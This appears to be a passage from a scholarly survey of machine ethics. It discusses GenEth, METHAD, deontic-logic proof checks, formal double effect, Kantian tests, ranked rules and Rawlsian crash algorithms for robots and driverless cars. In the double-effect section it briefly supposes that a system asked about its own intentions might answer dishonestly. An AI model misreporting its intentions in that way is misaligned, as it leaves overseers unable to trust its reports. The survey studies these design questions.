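MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes its successor, which begins with no duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases. The ethicist names the morally relevant features of two possible acts, rates how strongly each feature is present, and says which act is better. The program turns each feature into a duty to maximise or minimise it.

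An act is then a tuple, an ordered list of duty scores. A case is the difference between two tuples. Subtracting the worse act's scores from the better act's gives a positive case, and the reverse gives a negative case. A principle consists of one or more clauses, each setting a minimum difference for every duty. One act is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

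GenEth starts with minimums so low that every case passes, then raises them until no negative case passes. If this excludes a positive case, the program adds a clause to cover it.

The Andersons illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The first three duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver is moving into a clear lane.

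- Take control: (1, −1, −1)
- Leave the driver alone: (1, −1, 1)

The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). The minimums start at (−2, −2, −2), so both cases pass. Raising the third minimum to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. At this stage the principle requires only that an act not be much worse for the driver's autonomy.

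In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead.

- Take control: (1, 1, −1)
- Leave the driver alone: (1, −1, 1)

Now the ethicist prefers taking control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The old principle gets both wrong, since it excludes the positive case and admits the negative one. GenEth starts again from the lowest minimums and ends with two clauses. One act is preferable to another if

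- its lane difference is at least −1 and its autonomy difference is at least −1, or
- its lane difference is at least 1.

The program now handles all four differences correctly. If the ethicist later gave opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program would detect a contradiction, and she would have to name a feature she had missed or use a finer scale. New cases can also introduce new features. For example, the case of a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm.

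The same scheme applies when a patient refuses medicine. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim score a case in which the drug would only make the patient more comfortable. With the duties in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, notifying the supervisor scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons hold that the robot should not notify, so the positive case is the second set of scores minus the first, (0, −2, 4).

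Suppose an ethicist adds a second patient, who would suffer severe harm without the dose, and judges that the robot should notify. With illustrative scores of (2, 0, −2) for notifying and (−2, 0, 2) for not notifying, the positive case is (4, 0, −4). Raising the minimums as little as possible again gives two clauses. An act is preferable if

- its non-maleficence difference is at least 1, or
- its non-maleficence and autonomy differences are both at least −3.

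A third patient faces moderate harm. Notifying scores (1, 0, −2) and not notifying scores (−1, 0, 2). The difference in favour of notifying is (2, 0, −4), which satisfies the first clause. The difference in favour of not notifying is (−2, 0, 4), which satisfies the second. Each act counts as preferable to the other, so the robot has no instruction. This contradiction shows exactly where a judgement is missing, but an ethicist has to repair the principle by judging the case. If she thinks notifying is right, the −3 for non-maleficence rises to −1, and if she thinks it is wrong, the 1 in the first clause rises to 3.

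The published driving principle still has a similar flaw after six cases. One clause makes an act preferable whenever it keeps the car in lane better, and another whenever it better prevents imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would mean steering back, then taking control and leaving the driver in control are again each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. A designer would still want to search for such conflicts before putting the car on the road.

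In an interview published as *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that a machine whose duties are very closely tied can pick either act when time runs out. That is sensible for real ties. The third patient's case is not a tie, because one act may be clearly better even though the examples don't settle which.

The robot also could not use the MedEthEx principle, because that principle treats a considered refusal differently from a mistaken one, and the robot does not have the patient's reason for refusing.

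### How far five ethicists agreed

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by comparing their answers with people's. The test compares the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

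The five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions, and most of them did on the other 11.

However, about 60% of the questions were training cases, whose answers GenEth had received in advance. Agreement on those shows that the program fitted its examples and that other ethicists mostly share the judgements behind them, but not that the principle extends to new cases. Only 11 questions tested that, and agreement on them could be as low as 69% (38 out of 55) if they account for every disagreement. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, overall agreement falls to 85% (95 out of 112).

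Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and think they could improve it by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might raise the score merely by making the test easier, since picking out the relevant features is a large part of moral judgement. A robot on a ward would face harder situations, in which nobody had picked them out beforehand.

The result shows only that, in four narrow areas, a handful of ethicists mostly accepted verdicts based on principles that a program had drawn from a few examples. It is weak evidence of reliability because so few of the questions were new. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, which was the subject of MedEthEx. The Andersons reply that designers are unlikely to let a machine act alone in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in areas where machines are more likely to work.

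### A clinical adviser built on weighted links

Besides refused treatment, hospital ethics committees deal with cases such as parents who want to stop a child's chemotherapy or families who demand care that can no longer help. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built METHAD to advise on this wider range of cases. It applies Beauchamp and Childress's principles to the question of whether to go ahead with a treatment, except for justice, which the team left out because there is no agreement on how to share medical resources fairly.

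METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named nodes joined by weighted links. Some nodes hold facts about the patient, others stand for the principles, and one holds the recommendation. There are 21 nodes and 54 links. At each step, every node that receives links updates its value:

New value = S(Σ weight × value of each node that feeds it)

Here S is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program repeats the step until the values settle. A final recommendation near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and one near 1 means strong support.

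The principles enter through about twenty questions that medical staff answer, if possible with the patient.

| Principle | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | How much the treatment may add to the length and quality of life, how likely that is, and whether the patient would rather live longer or better |
| Non-maleficence | How much the treatment may take away from either, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to run the risk |
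| Autonomy | Whether the patient is of age and able to decide, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes |

The user also describes what would probably happen without the treatment, because the value of an extra month of life can vary greatly between patients. Unlike MedEthEx, METHAD takes probabilities as separate inputs.

For training, the team gathered 69 cases from published collections and labelled each by whether the treatment should go ahead. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists chose the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. A genetic algorithm then set the weights. It starts with random guesses, keeps those whose results best match the labels, combines them to make new guesses, and occasionally changes some at random. The team also added copies of the cases with one fact changed in each,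 to teach the program which facts matter.

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and ten models for each split. If a recommendation of 0.5 or more counts as approval, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The test figure matters for reliability because those cases were unfamiliar to METHAD. Test agreement also varied by subject, from 92% for refused treatment to 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, although there were only three mental health cases.

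At first, METHAD's recommendations were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. It had learned that large benefits with few side effects favour treatment, and it gave autonomy too little weight against them. Fixed weights fail on this kind of case in MedEthEx's table. MedEthEx could handle it with a single clause, whereas Meier and colleagues had to add more examples in which autonomy was decisive. That worked, but some unusual combination of facts might still outweigh a competent patient's refusal.

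Meier and colleagues also say that METHAD needs hundreds more cases, may lack a relevant input, and will always be harder to follow than a good discussion among clinical ethicists. They concede that the committee decisions it imitates are not morally objective. They do not intend METHAD to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and suggest using it to train students or give families informal guidance.

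### From what ethicists think to what is right

That last concession raises a problem for every program in this section. The philosopher Tae Wan Kim and co-authors have raised it in several papers, beginning with *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018). A valid argument cannot go from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical. Likewise, the fact that ethicists would accept the religious patient's refusal implies nothing about what a robot should do unless their agreement is a good guide to what is right.

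The Andersons do not claim that machines should copy people in general. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says that human beings are far from ideal and that designers can do better than model their behaviour. Kim and co-authors classify the Andersons' method as a hybrid, partly anchored in moral values, and contrast it with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist remarks from Twitter users.

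In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) consider two ways the Andersons might answer the objection that their approach derives moral principles from facts about what people think, and find both inadequate. On one reading, the Andersons assume that experts' intuitions usually match valid moral principles. Checking this would require already knowing the valid principles, and a designer who knew them could program them directly. On the other reading, the Andersons follow Ross in holding that people can perceive right and wrong by careful reflection, somewhat as they perceive logical truths. Moral facts would then not be ordinary facts about what people think. Kim and co-authors find such moral properties mysterious, and they doubt that the theory could guide a machine when thoughtful experts perceive different things.

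They also question whether ethicists are experts in the relevant sense. The early evidence was indirect, because the review Hooker and Kim cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and, as they admit in a footnote, does not test their intuitions. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites further research and concludes that professional ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. If so, a program trained on those judgements would reproduce the errors, and checking its answers against more ethicists' judgements, as the Ethical Turing Test does, might not reveal them.

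Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. They argue that the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. The Andersons' programs do not add up their scores, but this would be a serious fault in a program that did. One clause in MedEthEx makes it right to accept a fully autonomous decision, however the options differ on other duties. A similar clause could protect the manager regardless of the number of shareholders, provided that the ethicists supplied a case that called for it.

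The Andersons answer the main objection by defending their reliance on experts. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they argue that expertise in ethics "comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they add that most ethicists reject the idea that moral questions have no single correct answer, and that people now agree on many questions they once disputed, such as whether slavery is wrong. Where ethicists still disagree, the program can at least show whether they see different features or score or weigh them differently.

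This reply partly succeeds, because the Andersons can avoid the logical error by stating the missing premise that when informed ethicists agree after careful thought, their verdict is probably right. That premise is open to dispute, but every approach needs some moral premise. Kim and co-authors suggest that designers start from valid principles, which assumes that designers can identify them. People usually test a principle partly by asking what it implies in cases where they feel sure of the answer. The evidence of bias is more damaging because it bears on whether the premise is true. It matters least when ethicists reach the same verdict however the case is worded and can give reasons for it.

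METHAD is more open to criticism if anyone treats its output as a moral verdict, because some of its labels are predictions of what a committee would decide. It does not need the premise if it is treated as a model of how committees reason, which is closer to what Meier and colleagues claim.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen et al., 2019), the Andersons repeat that they want a human involved in disputed cases. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine cannot always avoid choosing, because not making a choice is itself a choice. For example, if a patient refuses a dose and a care robot waits for an ethicist's ruling, the robot has accepted the refusal in the meantime.

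## Can logic rule out forbidden acts before the machine chooses?

A robot that waits for an ethicist's ruling may do harm in the meantime. Some researchers therefore propose deciding beforehand which acts are forbidden, writing those prohibitions in a formal logic, and letting the machine act only after checking them. Unlike the principles that MedEthEx and GenEth learned, which are used to judge which of two acts is better, a prohibition rules out an act however much good it would do.

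### A logic of obligation

Deontic logic adds the idea of obligation to ordinary logic, using the symbol O from the argument against genuine dilemmas. Here O(A) means that A ought to be the case. A is forbidden if O(not A) holds, and permitted if it does not. The standard version has two main axioms:

- If it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be the case, then B ought to be the case.
- If A ought to be the case, then it is false that not-A ought to be the case.

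The second axiom means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This turns a genuine dilemma into a contradiction, so a programmer who adopts standard deontic logic assumes that such dilemmas do not exist.

The standard version also leaves out who has to act. "The patient ought to get her painkillers" does not specify whether the robot is the one who must fetch them. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) uses the philosopher John Horty's richer logic, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to it that something happens.

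### Proof before action

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that a robot should perform an act only if it can prove the act permissible. People choose an ethical code and write it in English. The code may mix theories, for example by weighing consequences when setting painkiller doses but following strict duties on mercy killing. Programmers translate the code into logic and add general truths about time and action and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to prove the act permissible. If it cannot determine whether the act is permissible, the robot stops and human overseers take over.

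A rule that lets a robot act only if it can prove the act is permitted is stricter than one that lets it act unless it can prove the act is forbidden. If the robot's ethical code doesn't cover an act, the first rule stops the robot and the second lets it go ahead. The stricter rule is safer only where stopping is safe, and stopping is often unsafe on a hospital ward.

In the paper's example, two robots work in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medication to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes and asked which of them guarantees the best outcome, in which neither robot does either. Only the code that forbids both acts does. This is unsurprising, because the example assumes that the robots meet their obligations, and that code states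 both obligations. The example shows that the method works, but not how hard it would be to write a code for a real hospital.

Real hospitals also contain people who neglect their duties, and standard deontic logic copes badly with them. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
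2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not perform the surgery.

By the first axiom, lines 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. An ordinary situation therefore produces a contradiction in the logic. Because a contradiction implies everything, a robot that acts on proofs could then prove any act permissible, including switching off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem and were adapting other deontic logics that can handle it. They also qualify their guarantee that robots will do whatever is obligatory, making it "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". A dilemma is such a conflict, so the guarantee does not settle what the robot will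 do in one.

### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

The most studied prohibition in this field is on causing harm as a means to a good result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect of that result is sometimes permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check.

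They tested it on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In one version, the agent can throw a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, usually called the footbridge case, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Each death counts as −1, so either act gains 1 overall, and the required margin is 0.5.

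| Condition | Throw the switch | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden in itself | Met | Met |
| The good exceeds the harm by the required margin | Met | Met |
| The agent intends at least one good effect | Met | Met |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Met | Met |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Met | Not met |
| The agent would rather not have to act at all | Not programmed | Not programmed |

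The result depends on the fifth condition. To check it, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then tests whether the good effect still follows. The diverted trolley would miss the two people even if no one were on the side track, so the death there is a side effect. The death of the person who was pushed is a means, because nothing else would stop the trolley.

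Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the deletion test becomes unintuitive when the same object is involved in both the good and the bad effect. This is common in medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous for an hour and then cures her. If the program deletes the patient, there is no cure, so her nausea would count as a means to the cure and the robot could not give her the drug.

HERA, a software library for robots, has a different test for whether a harm is a means to a good effect. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) explain that a programmer describes each situation as a network of causes and effects and gives each effect a positive or negative value. HERA's five conditions closely resemble the first five in the table, but its test for means removes only the harm and leaves the person in place. If the good effect then disappears,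 the harm was a means.

In one case, a care robot falsely tells an old man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. A utilitarian calculation permits the lie because his health is worth 5 and the false belief subtracts only 1. HERA's version of double effect forbids it because the robot uses the false belief to produce the health. In another case, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death, though many people would say that the crew killed him.

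HERA can permit or forbid the push in the footbridge case, depending on how the programmer draws the network. If the push causes the death and the death stops the trolley, the death is a means and HERA forbids the push. But the programmer could equally have the push put a body on the track, and have the body's presence cause two separate effects, a death and a stopped trolley. Removing only the death then leaves the trolley stopped, so the death counts as a side effect and HERA permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, one of the criticisms listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test avoids it here, because deleting the person also deletes the body.

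A robot cannot correct a faulty causal model by itself. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that HERA relies on people to build its causal models and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend judgements of permissibility from single acts to whole plans, so the programmer has longer causal chains to get right.

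The doctrine also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. The doctrine permits the act only for the other car, but an outside observer could not tell the two apart. If a system's inner workings are hidden, the only way to learn its intentions is to ask it, and its answer may not be honest. Their version of the doctrine also cannot handle uncertainty, so it treats a possible death the same as a certain one.

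### Could everyone act on the same reasons?

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant offered a different kind of prohibition. He forbade acting on a maxim unless the agent could will that everyone follow it. A maxim is a personal rule of action, such as "when I am short of money, I will borrow and falsely promise to repay". In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers proposed that a machine could treat Kant's test as a check for consistency. The program rewrites the maxim so that it applies to everyone, adds the result to its stored facts, and looks for a contradiction. If everyone made false promises, nobody would lend, so a false promise would no longer get the agent a loan. But the program can find this contradiction only if its stored facts include how lenders react, and logic alone cannot supply that information.

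Kim and colleagues build this division of labour into their design. For them, an action plan consists of an agent's reasons, C, and the action, A, that the agent takes them to justify. The plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that the following is possible:

(everyone who has reasons C does A) and (C is still true of the agent) and (the agent does A)

They call this a test proposition. The proposition comes from ethics, but one checks whether it is true by observation. Suppose somebody steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. An ambulance that used its siren on every trip would fail the same way if drivers came to ignore sirens, which one could find out by asking them.

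The test's result depends on how the designer describes the agent's reasons. A thief who steals only from shops with green doors on the third Tuesday of the month could generalise his plan without changing how shops behave. Kim and colleagues block this by requiring the most general conditions that the agent takes as a justification, so the green door is excluded unless it matters to the thief. There is at least a fact about what matters to a human, but a machine's reasons are whatever its designer typed in, and a designer who wanted a plan to pass could type in narrower ones.

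Kim and colleagues add a test for autonomy. One person's plan respects another person's autonomy if both of their actions can happen together, or if the reasons for those actions cannot both hold. A passer-by who drags a pedestrian out of the path of a car does not violate her autonomy, since she planned to cross only if no car was coming. Similarly, suppose a patient skips her dose because she thinks missing it is harmless. If a robot notifies the doctor because missing it is dangerous, the two reasons contradict each other, so her autonomy is intact. Another patient also refuses his medicine, but he knows the danger and does not want the doctor told. His plan conflicts with the robot's, so the robot may notify the doctor only if he agreed to such reports beforehand.

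Probability is a weak point here too. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who must decide whether to brake for a pedestrian when another car is close behind. They hold that braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind because it is possible, even if improbable, that the cars will not collide. The test therefore cannot distinguish a slight risk of collision from a near certainty.

HERA includes another Kantian requirement, that one should never treat people merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes formulas that let the software check whether a plan uses someone as a means and whether that person is also one of the plan's ends.

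### When the rules collide

A list of prohibitions can rule out every option, so designers need to decide in advance what the machine should do then. The simplest answer is to rank the rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The aircraft chooses the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. It lands in an empty field if there is one, and otherwise on an empty road, at some risk to property. It would use a field with people in it only as a last resort.

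Another approach gives rules exceptions. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, a rule can apply unless the program can show that an exception holds. For instance, a care robot might keep a refusal private unless it can show that there is an emergency. If information about an emergency is added, the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. In classical logic, adding information never removes a conclusion. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) uses the technique to work out which events caused which. Programs that use it still need a ranking. Suppose one rule is "notify unless you can show that you should stay silent" and another is "stay silent unless you can show that you should notify". The program then returns two answers, each consistent on its own, one for notifying and one for staying silent, and does not choose between them.

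In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) propose another design, which combines ranked rules with calculation. They imagine a hospital robot with enough battery to revive a patient but not to reach its charger afterwards. If the robot expects other emergencies later, recharging instead of reviving the patient may have the highest expected value. They think people would never trust a robot that left the patient for this reason. In their design, the highest-ranked principle that applies to the situation first filters the options, and the robot then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value. They set aside the case where principles of equal rank rule out every option.

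Take the refused dose from the earlier calculation, with a 30% risk of severe pain. Suppose the robot has two principles, the more important one first:

1. If the patient has thought the refusal through, accept it.
2. If missing the dose could cause severe harm, remind the patient or notify the doctor.

If the refusal is considered, the robot accepts it, although accepting has the lowest expected value of the three acts. If it isn't, the filter permits only reminding and notifying, and the robot reminds, since reminding has the higher expected value (−0.80 against −0.85). This seems sensible, because the robot can compare expected values but can't use them to override a competent patient's decision.

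But like the MedEthEx principle, the filter depends on information the robot does not have, in this case the patient's reason for refusing. Baum and colleagues recognise the general difficulty and propose a second version for uncertain situations. The robot multiplies each principle's weight by the probability that the principle applies, then adds the expected value of the act. With illustrative weights of 6 and 4, the totals are as follows.

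| Probability that the refusal is considered | Accept | Remind | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| 80% | 3.60 | 3.20 | 3.15 |

At 70%, the robot keeps reminding a patient who has probably made up his mind, even though the principle that protects him ranks higher. It stops at about 73%. If the first weight were 10 instead of 6, it would stop at 44%, and the ranking of the principles gives no reason to prefer either weight. Baum and colleagues accept that this version can no longer offer strong guarantees. They say that the robot's behaviour would still be justifiable, since it could always state its reasons for acting. They also say that dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons need the stricter filter.

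### Learning which reasons count

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis that Kevin Baum later advised, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Designers often try to make such agents moral by adding moral rewards, but this tends to make the agents judge acts by outcomes alone. Dargasz instead keeps moral reasoning in a separate module.

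The module holds default rules, each linking a morally relevant fact to an obligation, and a ranking for when the agent cannot meet every obligation. The agent starts without the rules. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" tells it which reason it overlooked, and it adds a rule or changes the ranking. Other components make the agent comply. A shield can block forbidden moves, while a neural network learns to carry out duties that take several steps.

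Dargasz tested the design in a simulated world where an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also knock people in by colliding with them on the bridge. It has to learn a duty to rescue, a duty not to push, and which of the two takes priority. In these first experiments, the agent learned its reasons from the feedback and behaved as they required. Dargasz also ran variants with chance events and a larger map, and reports that the design showed promise in a comparison with an agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards.

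The result is encouraging as engineering, but it is weak evidence about moral judgement. The judge in the experiments was a program following rules, so the agent only had to recover rules that somebody had already written. A human judge would be less consistent. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the design neglects consequences and their probabilities, and proposes expected outcomes as a future basis for ranking reasons. This neglect matters even in the bridge example. Dargasz regards pushing one person off the bridge to rescue another as arguably sound reasoning for an agent that ranks rescue higher. But a rule triggered by the mere presence of people on the bridge would give the same answer if three people were standing there. Double effect would forbid the push in both cases if those pushed were going to drown, because the good would not outweigh the harm.

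### What a proof guarantees

Proofs can cover the program that chooses between acts, as well as a single act. To prove things about the program, engineers often use model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. Dennis and Fisher report using it on a robot that followed Asimov's laws when deciding whether to step between a person and a hazard. The model checker checked every way two or three candidate actions could compare under the laws. It found that whenever the robot chose an action that broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, every alternative broke the first or second.

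No number of trials could show that, but the result covers only the robot's choices given certain predictions. The check supplied the comparisons between actions directly, so it did not test whether the robot's simulator would predict danger correctly. It also would not have caught the dithering in Winfield's experiments, because each separate choice there obeyed the rule.

A program can also apply a principle correctly to a description that contains a mistake. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work, a smart home that used double effect. There is a fire at night, and people can find their way out only if the lights are on. Everyone's safety has a value of +10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because they use electricity. Double effect forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, regardless of the amounts, so the home would not evacuate its occupants. The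 designers had not foreseen this, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that members of the public would have noticed the problem if asked to approve the rules.

They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on, so that it no longer lies on the path to safety. This fixes the smart home case, but the same change permits the push in the footbridge case by treating the death as a further result of the body's being on the track. The logic provides no basis for accepting the change for electricity and rejecting it as an evasion for a death, so someone has to make that judgment.

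Defenders of proof can grant all this and still argue that the alternative is worse. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that a robot can pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody tried. They say a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, which people can read and dispute. Dennis and Fisher add that designers can check the rules as well as the program, by picking scenarios with an uncontroversial answer and verifying that the machine always gives it. The smart home fails one such requirement, "Evacuate if there is a fire, whatever else is true."

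The reply is good when the relevant facts are few and instruments can measure them, as when an aircraft looks for an empty field. Bringsjord and colleagues also advise against using robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in plain language. The care robot's principle about considered refusals can be stated in plain language, but the robot still cannot tell when the principle applies.

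## How should unavoidable harm be shared out, and who should decide?

A rule against causing harm cannot guide a machine when every option harms somebody. A driverless car that cannot stop in time may have to hit one person or another, and a hospital with one kidney and two patients must turn one of them away. Some designers look to moral theory for a fair rule to decide who bears the harm, while others ask the public and program the answer.

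### Putting the worst-off person first

In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) argues for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. His first argument comes from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in society they would be. Anyone who might turn out to be the worst-off person has a selfish reason to care how that person fares. Leben applies the rule to goods that everyone needs whatever their plans, such as life and health. For car crashes, he compares people's probabilities of survival.

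The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person behind the veil would maximise expected value instead. Suppose one arrangement gives six people 10 units each, and another gives one of them 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six expects 10 units from the first and 20 from the second. Leben accepts the arithmetic but follows Rawls in hiding how many people are in each position, so that nobody behind the veil can work out the odds. This looks like designing the veil to produce the rule, and Leben needs his second argument to justify it.

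That argument starts from the idea that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation between self-interested creatures, so Leben judges moral theories by how well they solve these problems. In one of his games, two players called Sean and Ethan each decide whether to cooperate.

| Who cooperates | Sean gets | Ethan gets | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only Sean | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
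| Only Ethan | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. Maximising the total would require Ethan to let Sean exploit him. Maximin selects mutual cooperation, which leaves both better off than selfishness would.

This game is very different from a crash, where no option is good for everyone and there is nothing to cooperate on. Rules other than maximin also pass the test. For instance, multiplying the two players' payoffs selects mutual cooperation too, because its product is 4, compared with 0, 0 and 1 for the other outcomes.

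### One crash under three rules

The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a crash based on Leben's earlier writing. Four pedestrians stumble into the path of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it will still hit them, and each pedestrian will have a 5% chance of survival while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian will have a 99% chance and the passenger 1%.

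The expected number of survivors is 0.99 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.19 if the car brakes and 0.01 + 4 × 0.99 = 3.97 if it swerves, so a car that maximises this number would swerve. A car that follows maximin would brake, because maximin compares only the lowest individual chance of survival under each action, which is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving.

If the lowest chances are equal, maximin needs a tiebreaker. Leben now uses a version called leximin, which removes one of the tied people from each option, compares the next worst-off, and repeats until one option is better. It picks at random only if every comparison is a tie. His earlier version removed everyone who shared the lowest score. He abandoned it because it could not choose between the outcomes (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody.

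The three rules part as follows when the passenger's chance of surviving the wall changes and everything else stays the same.

| Passenger's chance in the wall | Greatest total | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
| 5% | Swerve | Tie | Swerve |
| 6% | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

In the middle row, the worst-off person has a 5% chance of survival whether the car brakes or swerves, so leximin compares the next worst-off person under each option. That person has a 5% chance if the car brakes and a 99% chance if it swerves, so the car swerves.

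Under leximin, the number of pedestrians affects the choice only when there is an exact tie. At 4.9% the car would brake whether there were four people in front of it or forty. No crash model is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so tiny errors could decide who dies, and an observer could hardly predict the choice. A designer might treat nearly equal chances as ties, but the car's ranking of its options could then become circular. Suppose chances within two percentage points of each other count as tied, and three options have lowest chances of 5%, 6.5% and 8%. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. The ranking is circular if the tie-break favours the first over the second and the second over the third.

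The crash also shows how much depends on Leben's two arguments. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved, so maximin is attractive only if the veil hides the numbers. Multiplying everyone's chances, which gave the same result as maximin in the cooperation game, would make the car swerve even in the top row.

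### Objections from injuries, helmets and transplants

In *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Feldhaus (2026) discusses several criticisms by the philosopher Geoff Keeling. One is that Rawls used the veil only to choose principles of justice, then restored information in stages, so that people had full information by the time they applied the rules to particular cases. A crash belongs to that last stage. This reading of Rawls is fair, but Leben could stop appealing to Rawls's authority and rely on the argument from cooperation.

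Another of Keeling's criticisms is harder to answer. Leben's rule would have a car inflict lifelong, disabling injuries on any number of pedestrians to prevent one passenger's death. Leben replies that such a crash is very improbable, and that he would rather be an injured pedestrian than a dead passenger. Feldhaus points out that not everyone prefers life in any condition, since some people choose euthanasia. Even someone who shares Leben's preference could think that a hundred such injuries are worse than one death. Leben's appeal to improbability is also hard to reconcile with his reason for studying rare crashes, which is that driverless cars ten times safer than human drivers would still have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States.

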